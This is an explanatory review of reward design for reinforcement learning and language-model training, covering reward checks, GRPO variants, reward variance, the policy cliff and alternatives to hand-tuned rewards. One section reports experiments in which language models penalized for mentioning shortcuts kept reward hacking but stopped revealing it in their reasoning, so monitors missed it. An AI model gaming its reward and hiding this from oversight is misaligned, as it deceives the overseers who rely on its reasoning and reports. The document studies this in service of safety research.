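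Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for a reward function. A reward that fails any of the first five in the table has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning sign.

| Problem to look for | What they found in the driving research |
|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the task | 13 of 19 publications used shaping; of the 8 examined closely, none separated it from the true reward |
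| A ranking of outcomes that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | A racing agent that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing considerations | All 10 rewards lacked at least one, such as passenger comfort |
| Considerations counted twice | No count given; an example would be penalizing both collisions and repair costs |
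| Design by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 publications |

The second check needs only arithmetic. In the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, a car gets 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 for ending up entirely outside its lane and 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated the returns for a one-kilometre route: 1,003 for a car that completes it, 501 for a car that crashes halfway, and 0 for a parked car. The crashed car's return is lower than the first car's almost entirely because it misses the second half of the route.

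A reward can rank these three outcomes correctly and still allow far too much risk. One reward for crossing an intersection subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. By the researchers' estimates, crossing safely gives a return of 0.8, waiting until time runs out gives −1, and crashing gives −10.1. To find out how much risk the reward allows, they looked for the probability p of a safe crossing at which driving is worth exactly as much as waiting:

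0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is about 0.83, so a car that crashed at one crossing in seven would have a higher expected return than one that never moved.

Some considerations are hard to measure. The share of the route completed is an obvious but flawed measure of a car's progress. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50% progress, but most passengers would much prefer the second. Obeying the law is hard to measure for a different reason. The penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these into a common unit.

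These findings are about published research, mostly in simulators, and don't show how companies write rewards for cars on public roads. The returns are also estimates that depend on assumptions such as the length of the route. But several of the errors are so large that different assumptions would hardly matter.

### People without expertise

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested whether people with no training do much worse than experts. They recruited participants online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, or a self-driving car picking up a passenger, and then had to specify an objective that would produce the behaviour shown.

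Each participant did this in two formats. To state a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a grid with points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. A reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was optimal under it.

| Test | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
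|---|---|---|
| Main study (15 people, 45 answers per format) | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that also showed facts becoming false (5 people, 15 answers) | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, without actions (15 people, 15 answers) | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour from a given objective (15 people, 45 answers) | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier, but in the main study many participants listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Including such a fact makes a goal impossible to achieve, whereas a reward can include points for intermediate steps. When the videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, the advantage of rewards disappeared. Participants still strongly preferred goals, and in the main study they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to state a goal.

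The researchers conclude that non-experts can specify rewards about as well as goals, but more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong. Four of the 21 correct ones also made other behaviour optimal, so an agent trained on them might not have done what the video showed. Without those four, the share of correct rewards falls to 38%.

The share of experts whose rewards were valid in the hardest layouts was also 47%, but the match is a coincidence because the tasks were very different. The non-experts wrote rewards for short tasks with no randomness, in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop. Their agents therefore could not do anything like standing at the water and drinking, the plan that made P25's reward fail.

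## Do the same problems arise when language models are trained with rewards?

Developers train language models with the same family of algorithms that researchers use for robots and grid worlds. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The model is the policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token.

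A language model usually receives its reward once, at the end of its answer. For a maths problem or a programming task, an automatic checker can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Qualities such as helpfulness have no such checker, so developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers and use it to score new ones. Training on these scores is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, which helps preserve what it learned earlier.

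### How GRPO turns scores into a training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular policy-gradient method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the checker or reward model scores each one. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (score − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores in the group

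Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The algorithm makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely, within limits on the size of each update. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

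Some equivalent rewards therefore have the same effect. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, if the designer adds up the rewards for the whole answer without discounting. The shaping terms then cancel except for the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every answer in the group. GRPO also avoids the low starting estimates that trapped Q-learning agents in the corridor, because it keeps no value estimates.

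But a reward can change in other ways and still rank the answers in the same order. Suppose three answers score 0, 0.1 and 1 under one reward and 0, 0.9 and 1 under another. The middle answer has an advantage of −0.48 under the first reward, so training makes it less likely, and 0.48 under the second, so training makes it more likely.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model also needs to give clearly different scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers to a prompt, drawn at random according to the language model's current probabilities.

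For example, suppose a language model gives a poor answer 60% of the time and a fair one 40% of the time, and almost never gives a good one. One reward model scores the three answers 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.01 and 1. Both are perfectly accurate. The reward variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5², or 0.06, with the first reward model and 0.000024 with the second. The second separates good answers from the rest very well, but the language model almost never writes a good answer, so this rarely affects training.

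Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

In the example, the variance is 2,500 times lower with the second reward model, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer. The bound holds whether we measure progress with the reward model or the true reward. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient, which is very small when the variance is low. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

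Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast. For example, an inaccurate reward model could give a high score to one good answer that the language model sometimes writes, and rank nearly all the others wrongly. Training would then quickly make the good answer more likely. The best reward model also depends on the language model. If two reward models give high scores to different good answers, each works well only for a language model that already writes the answer it scores highly. Razin and colleagues prove both results for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every possible answer.

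Two perfectly accurate reward models aren't always equivalent in the strict sense. Both give the best answer the highest reward, so they have the same optimal policy if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. But a language model gives different answers with different probabilities, and the two reward models can rank these mixtures of answers differently.

The distinction disappears if developers don't train the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the answers affects this choice, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

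### When a proxy beat the true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. Collecting human judgements is expensive, so they used an existing high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models to imitate its preferences, varying how many of the training examples came from Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth proxy by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores while keeping the scores in the same order. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

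| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

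Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For about the first two passes through the training data, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But with longer training, gains from a proxy levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall as the language model exploited the proxy's mistakes.

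Across the six reward models other than the true reward, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only six models, and the researchers deliberately made one of them both accurate and slow, so accuracy probably predicts the increase better in general than it did here.

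In a second experiment, several language models were trained with four publicly available reward models. The reward model that improved true reward the most differed between language models. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest variance for every language model. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match.

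The main experiments used a method called RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which can enlarge small differences. In a group of two answers, scores of 0 and 0.01 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 0.5. Razin and colleagues report that the theory's implications also apply to GRPO. However, the division can create a different problem when there are several rewards.

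### How GRPO can erase differences between rewards

Developers who want an answer to be correct, short and properly formatted usually score each quality separately, then apply GRPO to a weighted sum of the scores. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loses information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the model writes two answers per prompt.

| Totals for the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
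|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

In the second row, the better answer meets both requirements and the other meets neither. GRPO gives the better answer the same signal as an answer that meets only one requirement, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the results. When two rewards favour the same answer, their advantages reinforce each other. The method then rescales the totals across all the prompts in a batch so that they don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

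GDPO doesn't restore every difference between answers that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They write that GDPO would give one, but the two sets of advantages are opposites, so they cancel out when the rewards are weighted equally.

They first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software function and supply the right inputs. One reward was for correctness and the other for using the required format. The table shows averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

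| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division would also give the two rows of the earlier example different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But models trained this way never learned the format. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

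On maths problems, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens. The next table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The figures in brackets are the share of answers that exceeded 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% correct (91.5% too long) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
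| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. However, both methods left the models less accurate on AIME than before training, so GDPO's advantage there was mostly a smaller drop in accuracy. On easier benchmarks, the two methods often differed little in accuracy, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

### Rewards that move together

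In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) examine how GRPO scales advantages when there are several rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on the variance of each reward and on how strongly the rewards vary together. If they tend to rise and fall together, the total varies more and GRPO shrinks the advantages. Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful but object that a reward with large values can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, one has a variance of 14.17, which is 91% of the variance of the total. The other two are almost perfectly correlated, but this hardly affects the result.

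Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the top of the GRPO formula but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Correlations don't depend on scale, so every reward that varies within the group counts equally in the divisor. As a side effect, multiplying every reward by 10 makes the advantages 10 times as large, whereas in GRPO it changes nothing.

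Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards, including ones for code that had valid syntax, passed all the tests, resembled a reference solution or ran fast. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
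| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO had the best average score at every size, though it did not score best on every benchmark. GDPO and GRPO scored almost the same except at the largest size, so GDPO's advantage seems to depend on the task and the set of rewards.

The results also cast doubt on how much the erased differences matter. CorrGRPO did better than GDPO on these tasks, even though it erases the difference between totals of 0 and 1 and totals of 0 and 2, which Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to keep. For totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, and CorrGRPO gives advantages of ±0.5/√1 = ±0.5. For totals of 0 and 2, both rewards vary together, the four correlations add up to 4, and the advantages are ±1/√4 = ±0.5.

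### Easy rewards and hard rewards

A model often learns one requirement much sooner than another. In the maths experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, under both GRPO and GDPO. Its correctness fell at first because shortening an answer is easier than solving the problem.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by giving the length reward less weight. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers that were too long by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. As with the robots whose rewards arrived at different times, the weights alone didn't determine how much each objective influenced learning.

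Changing the form of the reward worked better. Liu and colleagues tried giving the length reward only if the answer was also correct.

| Answer | Total with separate rewards | Total with length rewarded only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Both versions of the reward give the highest total to a correct, short answer. If the model could always produce such an answer, both would have the same optimal policy. They differ only on short, wrong answers, but the model learns to write those first.

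With GDPO, the change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is higher than before training. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. More answers were too long in both cases, 12.3% with GDPO and 29.2% with GRPO. Part of this difference comes from a change in the task, since some problems may be too hard for the model to solve within 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the original reward gives the same score to a short wrong answer and a long correct one, and the new reward does not.

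*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem in models that identify things like aircraft and flowers in photographs. The reward for correct formatting quickly approached its maximum and diluted the influence of accuracy on the total reward. Like GDPO, their method normalizes each reward separately.

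Separate normalization doesn't fully solve this problem, because a reward that is nearly at its maximum can still have a large effect. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the one that doesn't gets a strongly negative advantage for format. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore reduce a reward's weight as the model masters it:

new weight = original weight × (1 − s)ᵏ

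Here s is the average reward in the current batch as a share of the possible range, and k controls the strength of the effect. Suppose k is 1, the original weights are both 1, and the model earns 95% of the possible reward for format but only 40% for correctness. The new weights are 0.05 for format and 0.6 for correctness. Under GDPO, an answer with an advantage of 1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness has a total of 1.0 before the final rescaling, so training makes it more likely. With the new weights, its total is −0.225, so training makes it less likely.

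Wang and colleagues report higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks, by up to 5% on AIME, while the easier objectives stayed close to the levels already reached. The main comparisons used only one training run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method also assumes that an objective with a low score can still improve. If a model gets only 40% of the correctness reward because the remaining problems are too hard for it, or because the checker is faulty, correctness still keeps its high weight. The formula also doesn't prevent the model from losing skills it has mastered.

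### The policy cliff

Equivalent rewards can look very different and still have the same optimal policies. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the opposite case, in which two almost identical rewards have very different optimal policies.

Suppose ten answers to a prompt tie for the highest reward, and the model chooses evenly among them. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.001 for one of them, the optimal policy is to give that answer every time. The combined probability of the other nine drops from 90% to zero, and a smaller bonus would have the same effect. But the optimal values change only gradually. Xu notes that if no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ).

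Ties like this are common in language-model training. When the answer is correct, a checker that grades only the final answer gives the same reward to careful reasoning, a lucky guess and a false justification. A tiny change in the reward can then determine which is optimal.

The jump barely lowers the original reward, since all the tied answers scored equally well on it. It matters only when the answers differ in some way that the reward doesn't measure. Designers can also use ties deliberately. Xu cites work by Aggarwal and Welleck, who subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which an answer missed a requested length. Their models learned to control the length of their reasoning and solved more problems than a model with a hard limit on tokens.

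A common way to smooth out the jumps is entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over several answers. A number α sets the size of the bonus, and the optimal probability of each answer is then proportional to e^(value/α). If two answers are worth 1 and 1.001 and α is 0.1, the better one has a probability of 50.25%, so a tiny advantage has a tiny effect. Xu proves that with this bonus, the optimal policy changes gradually with the reward. But the model also gives worse answers more often. With the same α, it still chooses an answer worth 0.9 27% of the time when the alternative is worth 1.

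Xu also trained a model of 72 billion parameters that can read text and images, using three reward models, one each for safety, human values and general requests. Xu trained a second version after slightly modifying only the safety reward model, and a third after removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Both changes caused large shifts in the results on safety and human-values tests.

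These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The theory describes optimal policies, while the experiment compares trained models that are probably not optimal. Xu acknowledges that random variation during training can also make separate runs differ. With one model for each condition, it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from the change in reward.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

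Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking. Penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating can make cheating harder to detect. In an OpenAI experiment that Xu discusses, a model trained with such a penalty passed programming tests without cheating more often than before. But when it did cheat, its reasoning gave no sign of it, and the monitor checking that reasoning almost never caught it.

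Google analysed a similar case in its safety work on the language model Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) present in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

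| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the first row are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, it hacked 126 times at the end for every 100 times at the start, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. But someone who searched only the reasoning for signs of hacking would have concluded that the penalty was working very well.

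A larger penalty for mentioning shortcuts would not help. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. A shortcut earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Raising the penalty to 2 makes a mentioned shortcut worse than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still earns 1, the highest reward available.

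Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop in the first run, although the evidence is limited and the first run was small.

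## What can be done instead of tuning one reward by hand?

Researchers disagree about what a reward should contain. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward the result they want, not particular ways of reaching it, and Knox agrees.

Many practitioners reply that agents can't learn from such rewards. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must travel 2 metres in 10 seconds while keeping its torque below 45 newton metres. This test is easy to write, but as a reward it is too sparse to learn from. Designers therefore add dense terms for speed, smooth movement and so on, then have to balance them; one benchmark for a robot dog has 15 objectives.

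Designers sometimes need to add guidance to the task reward, but they also sometimes add it out of habit. In Lee, Hong and Agrawal's experiments, robots learned far more from experts' dense rewards than from the task reward alone. In the Hungry Thirsty study, however, nearly all the experts shaped their rewards when the plain task metric would have been enough.

The two views conflict mainly because one hand-tuned function has to define the task and guide the learner. Most alternatives divide these two jobs differently. For example, constrained reinforcement learning separates limits from the main reward. The alternatives differ in how much the designer still has to get right, especially in whether they require a correct task metric.

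### Rewards with a fixed structure

Zhou and colleagues restrict the form of the reward to rule out many bad choices of numbers. Their method, Tiered Reward, is for tasks in which the agent should reach some states and avoid others. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best, and all states in a tier have the same reward. In the simplest case there are three tiers (obstacles, background and goals), and reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. The rewards must satisfy:

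obstacle reward < background reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the return from wandering through background states forever. If γ is 0.9 and each background step earns −1, this return is −10, so an obstacle must earn less than −10 and a goal more. If an obstacle earned −5, an agent next to lava and far from the goal would get a higher return by walking into the lava.

Zhou and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and the two policies differ in at least one of these probabilities. They prove that no policy dominates the optimal policy under a Tiered Reward, which a designer can write without knowing the transition probabilities. Rewards that only rank states in a common-sense order give much less protection. For a small grid with lava, Zhou and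 colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards that ranked lava below background and background below the goal. Under 90.5% of them, another policy dominated the optimal one.

The guarantee still leaves important trade-offs to the designer, such as how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is forever, for a return of −10, or try a crossing that leads to the goal 90% of the time and into lava 10% of the time. If the goal earns 0 and lava earns −20, crossing has a return of −2, so the agent crosses. If lava earns −1,000, crossing has a return of −100, so the agent stays. Both rewards satisfy the rule, and neither policy dominates the other.

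With more than three tiers, a stricter rule requires all rewards to be zero or negative, with magnitudes that grow exponentially from the best tier to the worst. For six tiers and γ = 0.9, suitable rewards are 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. The agent then moves up the tiers as fast as it can and avoids falling back.

In one grid world, where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, Q-learning agents also learned faster from a Tiered Reward than from a penalty of 1 per step. They learned far more slowly when the researchers used the tiers as a shaping potential instead. With the six values above, shaping would give an agent a reward of about 111 for every step it stayed in the worst tier, so starting estimates of zero would be much too low to encourage exploration. Tiered Reward was still the fastest when all the estimates started very high.

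Tiered Reward also did best with neural networks in three simple navigation games, but adding tiers did not always help. Neural networks often need rewards on a small scale, such as −1 to 0. On that scale, the second-best of the six rewards is −0.00009, which is hard to distinguish from the goal's reward of 0. In a game with four rooms, agents learned fastest with five tiers and more slowly with seven or nine.

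Rati Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presents methods for designing rewards that keep the optimal policy optimal, are informative enough to speed up learning, and are sparse enough for a person to understand. Informativeness and sparseness conflict. In the corridor, for example, the original reward is nonzero for only one move, while the more informative version penalizes a wrong move in every cell. One method, EXPRD, computes a reward that balances the two. Another, EXPADARD, keeps adapting the reward to the learner's current policy.

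Both methods need a teacher who already knows the optimal policy and its values. Zhou and colleagues object that this requires the true transition probabilities and a reference reward, which designers often don't have. Both methods therefore improve the guidance for a task that someone has already specified and solved. A third method, EXPLORS, lets the agent learn its own extra rewards without a teacher.

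### Reading the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep the hand-written reward but change how the agent uses it. Designers usually have particular environments in mind when they write a reward. The reward is good evidence of what they want there, but says little about situations they never considered. The agent therefore uses the written reward to infer a true reward that it cannot observe. The method assumes that:

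P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected true return of an agent that follows the written reward in the training environment, and β sets how skilled the designer is likely to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps with only dirt and grass. True rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for crossing lava would all produce the same behaviour on these maps, so the designer's written reward is consistent with all three. The robot then meets a lava field that it can cross or avoid by a detour with a reward of −3. If the three possibilities are equally likely, the average reward for crossing is 0, and a robot that maximized its expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, which is −10 for crossing, so it takes the detour.

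They tested the method on grid maps where lava covered 5% of the test maps but none of the training map. Their agents entered lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally. The method helped even when the designer had built no lava detector and the agent had only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Both kinds of agent did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

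The method needs no task metric, but the written reward must work reasonably well in the training environment, and the true reward must be among the possibilities the agent considers. Planning for the worst case also makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like, such as a pot of gold.

The Hungry Thirsty results suggest the basic assumption is often reasonable, since far more of the experts' rewards were valid in the easiest layouts than in the hardest. But many of the experts made the same kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple model of designers' errors and leave such systematic mistakes to future work.

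*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same kind of inference to make rewards easier to write. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment. If a map has only grass and gravel, for instance, the designer can ignore water when writing its reward. The method looks for true rewards that would explain all the written ones, and the robot plans with their average.

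Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. Thirty participants adjusted rewards for five grid maps, and 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than finding one reward for all the environments. It also reduced regret, the true return lost compared with the best plan, by 69.8% in new environments. Participants rated it much easier too.

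The advantage depended on how well the problem divided into parts. In further experiments, it was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. It disappeared when maps contained only two types, which made the trade-offs trivial, or all five, so the designer had to set every weight on every map. Average reductions across these experiments were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

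The participants also had an important advantage over real designers. They didn't have to decide what good behaviour was, because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take. The method makes it easier to turn a clear idea of the right behaviour into numbers, but someone has to supply that idea for each environment.

### Searching for weights automatically

In MORSE, a method by Xie and colleagues, the designer supplies a test of success and a list of dense reward terms, but not their weights. An inner loop trains an agent on the current weighted sum of the terms. An outer loop estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the trained agent's success on the test, then moves the weights in the direction that should improve it.

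A search that makes only small changes to the reward weights often gets stuck. In one experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to the right. Adjusting the weights gradually led to success in 30% of episodes. Restarting from new weights at regular intervals raised this to 50%, about as good as the best result from a grid search.

MORSE restarts with new weights only when progress has stalled, and is more likely to do so the more often the agent fails. An agent that fails in 80% of episodes has an 80% chance of getting new weights at each opportunity. MORSE tends to choose weights that differ from those it has already tried, but this tendency added little in a simplified test on 30 artificial problems. The average score was 0.873 out of 1, compared with 0.840 for purely random weights, and the results varied widely.

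On eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine objectives, MORSE did about as well as expert-tuned weights. It also did better than the search without restarts, especially when the weights could be negative. The search still takes a lot of computation because the agent's policy has to start again after each jump. Xie and colleagues warn that tasks with very many weights remain difficult. Reward overfitting is also still a risk because the weights are chosen for one learner.

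MORSE depends heavily on a correct task metric, because anything the metric omits has no influence on the final weights. In the experiments, the metric included limits on features of the robot's actions, such as torque. Xie and colleagues set these limits by training an agent with the expert-tuned weights and measuring the largest values it produced. The metric therefore already contained some of the expert knowledge that the search was supposed to replace. Xie and colleagues note that engineers often set such limits by experience.

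### Training one agent on many weightings

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) trains a single agent to handle many versions of a reward. The agent collects experience while pursuing the designer's reward, but the system stores each reward term separately so that it can later recalculate a step's reward with different weights. For example, a step that earns 2 for progress and −1 for energy use has a total reward of 1 if both weights are 1, and −2 if the energy weight is raised to 4.

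In a typical setting, half of the updates use the designer's weights. In the other half, each weight is multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. The neural network receives the weights as an input, so it can learn a different policy for each set of weights. Without this input, performance dropped sharply.

Training on the other rewards improved performance even on the designer's own reward, by about 10% across 23 simulated tasks. A network with 2.5 million parameters improved, but one with 0.3 million was too small to benefit. When Nauman and colleagues removed one alternative reward at a time in eight humanoid tasks, they found that rewards less correlated with the original tended to contribute more, although some made learning worse.

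A designer can also change the agent's behaviour after training by giving it new weights. On three tasks with alternative objectives such as different running speeds and standing heights, this agent scored an average of 0.58 on those objectives, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent. Its performance fell as the requested objective moved further from the one it had pursued during training.

This could greatly reduce the training needed for trial and error, because a designer could try several settings on one agent instead of training a new agent for each. But the designer still has to write the initial reward and judge which setting gives the right behaviour, and no setting can add a term that the designer forgot.

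### Writing tests in place of a reward

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) replaces the hand-written reward with tests that the designer writes. Pass-or-fail tests, such as whether a walking robot stayed above a certain height, define success. Indicative tests return numbers, such as the height itself, to guide learning. Both kinds of test apply to whole trajectories, so the designer doesn't have to rate individual steps.

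The algorithm compares trajectories in pairs and ranks the one that passes more pass-or-fail tests higher. If both pass the same number, it compares their results test by test, starting with the test that past trajectories have failed most often. If they are still tied, it compares the indicative numbers, starting with the measure that has improved least. A neural network learns to score trajectories in line with these rankings, and a second network divides each score into rewards for single steps. The agent learns from these generated rewards instead of a hand-written one.

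Yu and colleagues prove that training moves a policy closer to passing every test if the scores rank trajectories by their distance from the set that passes. Nobody knows this distance in advance, so the comparison rules are a rough substitute. The proof doesn't show that these rules always rank trajectories correctly.

One experiment shows what tests can achieve that fixed weights may not. A simulated two-legged walker had to run while keeping its body upright and high enough. The benchmark's reward, with each part scored from 0 to 1, was:

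(3 × height + upright)/4 × (5 × speed + 1)/6

Suppose the walker runs at full speed but stoops, so that its height score is 0.8 and its reward is 0.85. If it stands at full height but its speed score drops to 0.7, its reward is 0.75, so it gets more reward by stooping. In the experiment, the agent trained on this reward stayed upright but too low, even though height had three times the weight of uprightness. The agent trained with tests was just as fast and met all three requirements, though its movements were less steady.

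Across the simulated tasks in the paper, agents trained with tests did as well as or better than agents trained on the hand-written rewards. They improved more slowly at first, because the algorithm also had to learn the reward. However, they did much worse on some tasks when PPO was the learning algorithm.

The tests are a task metric divided into parts. Like constraints, they remove the need to decide how much one requirement counts against another, but they miss any requirement that nobody lists. Yu and colleagues built their tests from the components of the benchmark's rewards, so they didn't have to work out which measurements mattered.

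### Rewards written by language models

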